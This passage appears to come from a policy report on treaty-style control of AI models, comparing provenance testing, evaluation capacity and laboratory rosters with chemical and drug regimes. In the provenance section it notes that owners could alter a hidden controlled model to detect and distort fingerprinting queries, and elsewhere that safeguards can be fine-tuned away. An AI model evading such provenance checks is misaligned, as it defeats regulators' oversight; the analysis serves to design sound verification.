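The European Commission also doesn't count the computing used to train the teacher. A developer that assesses a distilled model for systemic risk must count the computing used to generate the teacher's answers, including discarded ones, if those answers aren't public. It must also count the computing used to train any existing weights it builds on.

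Suppose a company has the 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier example write a trillion tokens of answers. At two operations per parameter for each token, that takes 4 × 10²³ operations. The company then trains an open model with 30 billion parameters on the answers, which takes 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹² = 1.8 × 10²³. If the open model's original training took 2.7 × 10²⁴, the total for all three steps is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The student is therefore well below the EU's line for systemic risk, although its teacher is well above it. The company doesn't become a provider either, because the threshold for that is a third of the open model's original training, or 9 × 10²³, and the distillation took only 5.8 × 10²³ even with the teacher's operations included.

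One practical argument for leaving the teacher out is that the web is full of text written by AI models, so any developer that trains on the web is to some extent distilling those models. The Commission excludes the compute used to generate public synthetic data, partly because it may be impossible to tell such data from other public text. A clause that covered every student of a controlled model might eventually cover every new model. New York's cost floor was one way to limit this. Another would be to cover only deliberate, large-scale training on one model's answers, although investigators would then have to prove what the developer intended.

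The US export entry for privately held model weights, which the government dropped in 2025, had the opposite weakness. It controlled the weights themselves, so a company abroad that trained its own model on a controlled model's answers would not have received anything the entry described, even if the new model had much of the same ability.

### Systems built around a model

A rule based on training compute cannot account for scaffolding, because scaffolding involves no training. In the EU, a company that builds a product on another developer's model is ordinarily the provider of an AI system, and its duties under the AI Act are separate from those of a model provider. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* gives the example of a company that markets such a product under its own brand after modest fine-tuning. The company takes on no duties as a model provider, and the original developer keeps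 its duties.

Scaffolding can still affect a model's status in the EU by another route. In its early answers to questions about the act, the European Commission named scaffolding as one reason why a model below the most advanced level might pose systemic risk. If somebody built a scaffold that made an ordinary model good at hacking, the Commission could designate the model as having systemic risk. The model would then have that status for everyone who used it, with or without the scaffold.

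Under the AI Act's rules for AI systems, a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system can also create new duties. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the AI Office was still writing guidelines on what counts as one. The high-risk rules won't apply until late 2027 or 2028.

California nearly adopted a broader approach in SB 1047, an earlier bill that covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with more than a set amount of computing power. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill also defined "post-training modification" to include giving a model access to tools or data, removing its safeguards, and combining it with other software. Mondaq's *New York Advances Frontier AI Bill* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

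The first version of New York's RAISE Act required developers to describe how they would test whether people could make a model more dangerous by modifying it, running it with more computing power, combining it with other software (as a scaffold does) or using it to create another frontier model. The amended act omits this from its list of what a safety framework must contain. It also excludes harm involving a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

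The earlier version's approach suits a capability category better. Evaluators can't test every scaffold people will build, but they can test a model with the best scaffold available and attribute the result to the model. Ordinary products built on that model would then need no separate determination. If a much better scaffold appeared later, evaluators would have to test the model again, which is one more reason for clearances to expire.

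Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider can't use a model's safeguards to argue that it falls outside the systemic-risk class, because the model still poses the risk they are meant to reduce. So fine-tuning the safeguards away doesn't change the model's class, and regulators don't have to detect each such version to know its status. A treaty that took safeguards into account when classifying models would need a new determination every time someone removed them.

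### Testing where a model came from

Any rule that depends on which model a system was derived from requires evidence of that origin, and owners may not supply it. *TokenPrint* (2026), a paper on tracing models' origins, notes that the documentation for open models may omit which model the developer started from.

Investigators who have both models' weights can compare them. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, while two models trained separately from scratch have weights with almost nothing in common. Researchers have used this difference to reconstruct family trees of fine-tuned models. The comparison won't connect a distilled model to its teacher, because the two needn't share any weights.

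Investigators can often only query a suspect model through an online service. *TokenPrint* describes a test that puts the same 250 factual questions to each model and records the tokens it ranks most likely to come next. The test then scores the overlap between two models' lists the way chemists score shared molecular fragments, dividing the number of shared tokens by the number of distinct tokens across both lists. Two lists of ten tokens with six in common therefore score 6/14, or about 0.43. The scores can be interpreted only because the researchers calibrated them against pairs of models with a documented relationship.

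The researchers tried this test on the small models that descend from DeepSeek's R1. The test consistently narrowed each one down to a few related models but could not reliably identify the exact parent. That may be enough for a class entry that controls every member of a model family, as it can be with the isomers of fluorofentanyl, because investigators don't need to know which member is the parent. If only one member is controlled, the test can't establish whether a model descends from it. Unrelated models may also give similar answers, since developers who work independently may train on much of the same text.

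Another method looks for traces of a developer's training data. Language models retain more from examples used late in training than from those used early. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents a statistical test based on this effect. If a suspect model's text fits the parent's late training examples better than the early ones, the suspect probably descends from the parent, because an unrelated model's text should not reflect the order in which another company used its examples. The method's strength is that investigators can calculate how likely such a pattern would be by chance, but they need the parent's training records, so the parent's developer has to cooperate.

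Error rates become important when investigators don't know which parent to suspect. Suppose a test wrongly reports a relationship for 1 per cent of unrelated pairs of models. If investigators compare an unrelated model with 455 possible parents, they should expect four or five false matches. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99⁴⁵⁵, or about 99 per cent.

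*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method for this situation and tests it on 455 models from Hugging Face. The method returns a set of likely ancestors of a suspect model, which can include several if someone merged models or fine-tuned them in a chain. The user chooses a confidence level, such as 95 per cent, and the set contains all the true relatives with at least that probability. The set may also contain unrelated models, so a model's presence in it is a reason to investigate but not proof of a relationship.

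All of these results apply more to honest owners than to determined evaders. *Stemma* (2026), another test that needs only text from the suspect model, assumes that nobody has adapted the model or its interface to detect, filter or alter the answers to the test's questions. That is reasonable when a developer is checking whether a customer has kept to a licence, but not for a treaty, because the owner of a hidden controlled model has good reason to make such changes. Investigators also need detailed access to the parent model. *Stemma* uses the probabilities that the parent assigns to each next token, and *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) assumes that the parent's owner does the checking. A treaty body would therefore need either its own copies of controlled models or a right to run tests on them at the developer's premises.

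*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* counts a model as derived if someone made it by further training or compressing an existing one, and as unrelated if someone trained it independently from scratch. A student model trained from scratch on a controlled model's answers doesn't fit clearly into either category. Legal drafters would have to decide where it belongs before any test could determine whether a particular model was derived.

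### Parents in chemistry

In the advice that a labelled form of a scheduled chemical belongs with its parent, "parent" refers to chemical structure, not origin. Isotope-labelled sarin is in Schedule 1 even if the chemist who made it never used ordinary sarin. Products also don't inherit the status of the chemicals used to make them. A factory can make an unscheduled product from a Schedule 3 precursor.

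The OPCW's advisers could ignore isotopes because they knew that swapping one for another barely affects how a chemical behaves. A few changes to AI models, such as saving the weights in another file format, are about as harmless. Compressing a model usually removes a little ability and seldom adds any. A treaty could count a model changed in these ways as the same item, and evaluators could check that assumption from time to time. Fine-tuning is more like replacing a group of atoms, which may do nothing or may turn a weak drug into a strong one, and nobody can tell which from the size of the change.

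This suggests different rules for controlled and cleared parents. A model derived from a controlled parent probably keeps most of the parent's ability, so regulators can reasonably presume that it is controlled and let its owner rebut this with a test, as a foundry can for a chip. The presumption is weaker for distilled models, and a minimum amount of computing, like New York's, would keep it from covering a spelling checker. A parent's clearance is much weaker evidence about its descendants, because it covers only the version and tools that evaluators tested. Someone who adds training aimed at a controlled ability should need a new determination, even if the training takes a fraction of a per cent of the original compute.

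## Can every state make these determinations?

A class entry binds every treaty member equally. When the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added the Novichok families to Schedule 1, Germany and the Marshall Islands took on the same duties. Germany has a military laboratory that specialises in such chemicals, but a state without one must still file accurate declarations and stop illegal transfers. It has to either rely on someone else's determination or let through chemicals it can't identify.

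### Where the designated laboratories are

The OPCW sends samples from its investigations to designated laboratories, which have proved in repeated tests that they can analyse such samples. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories for soil, water and similar samples, in 24 of the 193 member states. Fifteen are in Europe, counting Russia and Türkiye, and ten are in Asia. The United States has two, Australia and Brazil have one each, and Africa has none. Most of the laboratories belong to armed forces or defence research agencies.

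Four of the 29 laboratories were suspended in March 2026, so they could not receive real samples. They appear to be the ones in India, Japan, Poland and Romania whose published ratings fall short of the required standard. India has a second laboratory but the other three countries don't, so the suspensions left 25 working laboratories in 21 states.

The OPCW had 24 designated laboratories for environmental samples in June 2022 and, according to OPCW (2024), 30 by August 2024.

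To be designated, a laboratory needs accreditation under an international quality standard. It must also have taken part in at least three of the last five proficiency tests, and scored three As, or two As and a B, in the last three it took. Because the OPCW holds two tests a year, a newcomer needs at least a year of nearly perfect results. Once designated, it must normally take a test every year. OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* explains that the tests also cover the handling of samples, and that biomedical samples need a separate designation.

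Designation requires a much higher standard than a customs service needs to decide whether to hold a drum of chemicals, so states can do more than the map of designated laboratories suggests. South Africa has no designated laboratory, but the OPCW advertised a two-week course for chemists from African states at Protechnik Laboratories in Pretoria in June 2026.

OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) reports that 62 members had either no law to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention or only part of one. Officers in those states may have no legal power to stop a scheduled chemical, even if a laboratory has identified it.

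### Training for the others

The OPCW opened its Centre for Chemistry and Technology near The Hague in 2023. OPCW's *Call for Nominations for a Course for Analytical Chemists* (2026) advertised a four-day course there in November 2026 for chemists who support customs services in developing and transition economies. Participants were to practise preparing samples, running GC-MS and searching the OPCW's database of spectra. They were also to try handheld instruments and visit the Dutch customs laboratory. The OPCW offered to pay for travel and accommodation. OPCW's *Call for Nominations for a Course for Analytical Chemists* (2025) announced a similar course in Athens for customs laboratories in Africa.

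Applicants for the November course needed a chemistry degree, three years in an analytical laboratory and experience with GC-MS. The course can therefore improve a laboratory that already has an instrument and someone to run it, but it doesn't help a state that has neither. For laboratories that want to go further, the OPCW offers an easier competency test as a first step and a twinning programme in which two laboratories exchange staff.

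Between its annual conferences of 2024 and 2025, the OPCW held 106 events to build members' abilities, 20 of them using the new centre, for 2,591 participants. These figures measure attendance, and a better measure would be how many of the participants' laboratories later passed a test they had failed before.

### The UN's exercises for drug laboratories

Far more countries take part in the equivalent exercises for drugs. Twice a year, UNODC sends unknown samples to national drug-testing laboratories, which report what they find. The exercises are free, and more than 400 laboratories in over 110 countries have taken part, according to UNODC's *International Collaborative Exercises (ICE) Programme*.

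A laboratory can take part in a proficiency test and still get wrong answers. Newswav's *PDEA laboratory passes intl forensic proficiency testing* reports that the Philippine drug agency's laboratory correctly identified all eight substances in four vials in the second round of 2025. A laboratory that did badly would be less likely to issue a press release. UNODC publishes summaries of the results, but its *International Collaborative Exercises ICE 2017 round 2 summary report Biological Specimens* identifies each laboratory only by a random code that changes every round, so an outsider can't use it to tell which countries had trouble or to follow one laboratory from round to round.

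The OPCW, by contrast, publishes each designated laboratory's ratings by name, including a D for the Romanian one in 2024. A laboratory that wants to learn will join more readily if its results can't be used to embarrass it, but a state that has to accept another country's finding needs to know how good that country's chemists are. An AI treaty could therefore keep practice rounds confidential and publish the results of the tests that qualify an evaluator.

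Reports of new drugs give a rough idea of which countries can identify them. More than 150 countries and territories have reported new psychoactive substances, but UNODC's *Record high of 688 individual NPS reported worldwide in 2024* (2025) attributes the 101 that first emerged in 2024 to only 45 countries. This may be partly because new drugs reach some markets first. Toxicology laboratories, which find drugs in the blood of people who have been poisoned, are a still smaller group. The cases in a report by UNODC (2025) came from 20 laboratories in 13 countries, none in Africa.

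To make reference samples easier to get, UNODC runs a central source of them for major drugs, their breakdown products and precursors. These samples help a laboratory confirm heroin, but a class entry is mainly meant for drugs so new that no one has a reference sample. Countries also differ in the instruments they have. When the OPCW considered adding high-resolution mass spectra to its database, its senior chemist pointed out that some laboratories or countries might not have the equipment to record them.

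Even in rich countries, many customs laboratories lack the tools to fully identify a new drug. *Identification of 1-Butyl-Lysergic Acid Diethylamide (1B-LSD) in Seized Blotter Paper* notes that most of those in the European Union can't do it.

### What customs officials asked for

Participants at the Stimson Center's 2024 workshops, including officials from 13 countries, wanted structure-matching software that could run early checks and work offline. Many agreed that customs services would benefit from such tools but said they had to be affordable. The Stimson team built its prototype from commercial programs, so price could matter as much as accuracy.

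A web-based tool is easier to keep up to date than an offline copy, which will miss any chemical that governments have listed since the last download. This matters less for a class entry, because the rule stays the same when a new member of the family appears.

Printed codes are another cheap aid. Stefano Costanzi told the OPCW's scientific advisers in 2022 that China was considering QR codes for chemical bottles. An officer could scan the code with a phone to get information about the contents.

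### Who can test a frontier model

Fewer governments can test advanced AI models. The clearest examples are the United Kingdom, through AISI, and the United States, through CAISI. Both bodies' published tests of hacking ability come up throughout the dispute over Mythos and the Chinese models. The US National Security Agency and the European Commission can also evaluate models.

AISI and CAISI belong to the international network that has published guidance on automated evaluations. At its launch in November 2024, the members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Membership doesn't prove that a country can test a frontier model by itself, and members' starting budgets were uneven. In 2023 the British government announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became AISI, while in 2024 Canada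 announced C$50 million over five years for its institute.

The network's three joint exercises helped members align their methods, which is a different task from ruling on a disputed model. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 came closer to a shared determination, although no legal status depended on the result.

China, India and Russia were not among the AI network's founding members, but the chemical system includes these rivals. They have six of the 29 designated chemical laboratories between them.

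### Why AI adds to the inequality

A chemist can analyse any sample that comes into the country, but an AI evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed model properly, because the developer can withhold the weights, keep the safeguards switched on or close the account. The EU can threaten a developer that refuses with a large fine. A small country could pass the same law, but the developer might stop selling there rather than cooperate.

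The developer's own government can also cut off access. The US licence requirement of June 2026 applied to all foreign nationals, so a foreign institute would presumably have needed a licence to keep testing the two Anthropic models.

Computation is expensive too. In the earlier example, evaluators needed about 600 tasks to show that a model fell below a 50 per cent threshold. If each task used the full 50 million tokens that AISI has allowed in some tests, the total would be 30 billion tokens, which would cost $150,000 at an assumed price of $5 per million. Testing 40 models a year for three capabilities would then cost $18 million, excluding the pay of the people who write the tasks and read the results. The actual cost might be much lower because many runs would end early, but most governments have no budget for this testing.

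Even a wealthy state couldn't repeat the American determination, because the tasks and the threshold are classified. If it ran its own hacking tests and got a different answer, neither government could find out why.

### Models from outside the scheme

The US framework depends on developers who want to cooperate. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. An AI treaty would also fail to cover developers in countries that hadn't joined.

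If the foreign model is open, evaluators can download and test it without asking anyone, as AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3. In that respect, a rival's open model is easier to classify than an ally's closed one. But evaluators can start only after release, when copies may already be on thousands of computers, and they have no training records to guide their tests. They could not test a closed model that a company outside the scheme uses only internally.

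Governments can also regulate the people who use such a model within their borders. According to Axios, in 2025 the Trump administration considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they could guarantee the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. The Commerce Department considered adding developers to the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions. Liability would leave the determination to the hosting company, which knows much less about the model than its developer does. Listing a developer requires no such determination, because the restrictions apply whatever its models can do.

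### One central laboratory

States could leave difficult determinations to a single technical body. It would need to buy each instrument or write each test only once, and it would give every member the same answer. The European Union already does this for new drugs. When a customs laboratory can't identify a substance, it sends a sample to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, which has identified dozens of substances this way since 2014. This is good evidence that pooling works for a small number of hard cases among states with a common budget and legal system, but not that one laboratory could handle every doubtful package.

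A treaty body with global membership is more fragile. The OPCW's members paid their contributions so late in 2025 that it used up its whole cash reserve in October, and that reserve covers about five weeks of work at most. Its draft budget for 2026 and 2027 proposed only one new post for AI and data science, which also covered knowledge management. A body that tested frontier models would need dozens of specialists and would have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

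It would also have to persuade developers and their governments to give it access to the weights. If it kept copies of every controlled model, it would be an attractive target for thieves. It could avoid this by testing models on the developer's own computers, but then it would have to trust the developer to provide the right version.

### A roster and split samples

The OPCW has its own laboratory, but for important findings it divides a sample and sends the parts to different designated laboratories. The best recent evidence for this method comes from Ukraine, where the OPCW made three visits. After each visit, two laboratories working separately found CS, a riot control agent that members may not use in warfare, in grenade and soil samples. Ukrainian investigators had collected the samples, and OPCW staff confirmed that the chain of custody was intact.

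The two laboratories agreed in all three cases, which is encouraging, but CS is a familiar substance with a known spectrum. A new member of a chemical family would be a harder test. The findings covered only the identity of the substance, because the visits were not meant to establish who had used it.

Requiring two laboratories to agree greatly reduces false positives. If each one wrongly reports a controlled chemical in 2 per cent of clean samples, and their errors are independent, both will do so in only 0.04 per cent (0.02 × 0.02). But it also increases false negatives. If each detects a controlled chemical in 90 per cent of the samples that contain one, both will detect it in only 81 per cent. Their errors won't be independent if both laboratories rely on the same faulty entry in the OPCW's database.

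Another advantage of the roster is that no single country controls the answer. The OPCW doesn't disclose which laboratories analyse a sample, and it shares the work of testing the laboratories among different countries. For a biomedical test in early 2026, it chose a British defence laboratory to help prepare the samples and a Chinese military one to help evaluate the results (OPCW, 2025), so governments that disagree about a great deal can evidently cooperate on this work.

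Splitting a sample is easier with AI because every copy of a model is identical, while one half of a bag of soil may contain more of a chemical than the other. But each extra copy gives someone another chance to steal the model. The rule for combining results would also have to change, since one team's verified success should outweigh another team's failure.

A roster of laboratories does not change how unevenly they are distributed among states. States with no laboratory on the roster can use the listed laboratories' findings, but only if they can request a test and have some say in how the organisation chooses the laboratories.

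### Accepting another state's ruling

Under mutual recognition, every member would accept a ruling made by any other member. A country with no evaluators could control a model at almost no cost once a competent government had classified it. Developers would also like having to follow one procedure instead of fifty.

In the European Union, tariff rulings already work this way, but dual-use rulings don't. Tariff rulings are based on a common code, and a common court settles conflicts. An AI treaty might have neither, in which case developers would take their models to the most lenient authority, and a government that hoped to attract AI companies would have a reason to be lenient.

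The treaty could make a finding that a model is controlled apply everywhere at once, but require a second country to confirm a finding that it isn't. This would remove most of the benefit of seeking a ruling from a lenient country, but it would also let one hostile government block a rival's product until someone overturns the ruling.

### Regional centres

Staff at a laboratory in Pretoria or Gurugram are closer to the samples, know the local trade and can train people who couldn't spend two weeks in Europe. The OPCW scheduled courses in both cities in 2026. UNODC works with the World Customs Organization and Interpol on a programme for checking passengers and cargo that 45 countries support with money or other help.

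Regional training has reached many people, but its effect on determinations is less clear, and Africa still has no designated laboratory. The OPCW's scientific advisers said in 2022 that the competency tests were very useful to states building up their laboratories, and that entering the full proficiency tests was not necessarily the next step. On that view, a regional centre can succeed without being designated if it becomes able to identify chemicals for neighbouring customs services.

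Distance matters much less for AI, since evaluators can test a model from anywhere with a good connection. Regional centres would be more useful for work that depends on local knowledge, such as testing whether a model gives dangerous help in Swahili that it refuses to give in English. They could also spread the cost of evaluators among countries that could not afford their own.

### The right to a second test

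Any state or owner affected by a determination could have the right to ask for a second one. This right would matter most to countries that can't do their own tests and would otherwise have to accept a powerful neighbour's answer. The OPCW's practice of using two laboratories from the start provides some of the same protection.

An owner could keep requesting tests until one clears the model. Suppose a model has the ability that makes it controlled, and each test independently has an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If one negative result is enough to clear the model, the chance of clearing it is 20 per cent with one test, 36 per cent with two (1 − 0.8²) and 67 per cent with five. A second result should therefore be weighed alongside the first rather than replace it. The treaty would also have to limit the number of requests, let someone other than the owner choose the tester, and say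 whether the restriction stays in force during retesting.

If the state making a request must pay $150,000, the countries that most need the right to make one will rarely use it. But if requests are free, a government could use them to delay a competitor's release.

### Shorter lists for states that can't test

A treaty could make its class entries binding on every state but ask states without laboratories to enforce only a list of named items, which a central body would draw from the classes. The most experience with this comes from the Australia Group's list and the UN's list of drug precursors. Naming items doesn't guarantee good results, as the mismatched export and import reports show, but officers without a laboratory can do very little with a class entry alone.

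For AI, the central body could publish the names of controlled models, the companies that offer them and the hashes of any released files. A government with no evaluators could then ban local companies from hosting those models and require cloud providers to check for exact copies. This approach would miss fine-tuned versions and any model the central body hadn't tested yet.

Those gaps could attract people who want to avoid the full rules. A company could run an unlisted derived model in a country that enforces only the list and sell access over the internet, so customers elsewhere would not need to import the model. The treaty could close part of this gap by requiring states that enforce only the list to refer suspicious cases to the central body or the roster, which would decide under the full class entry.
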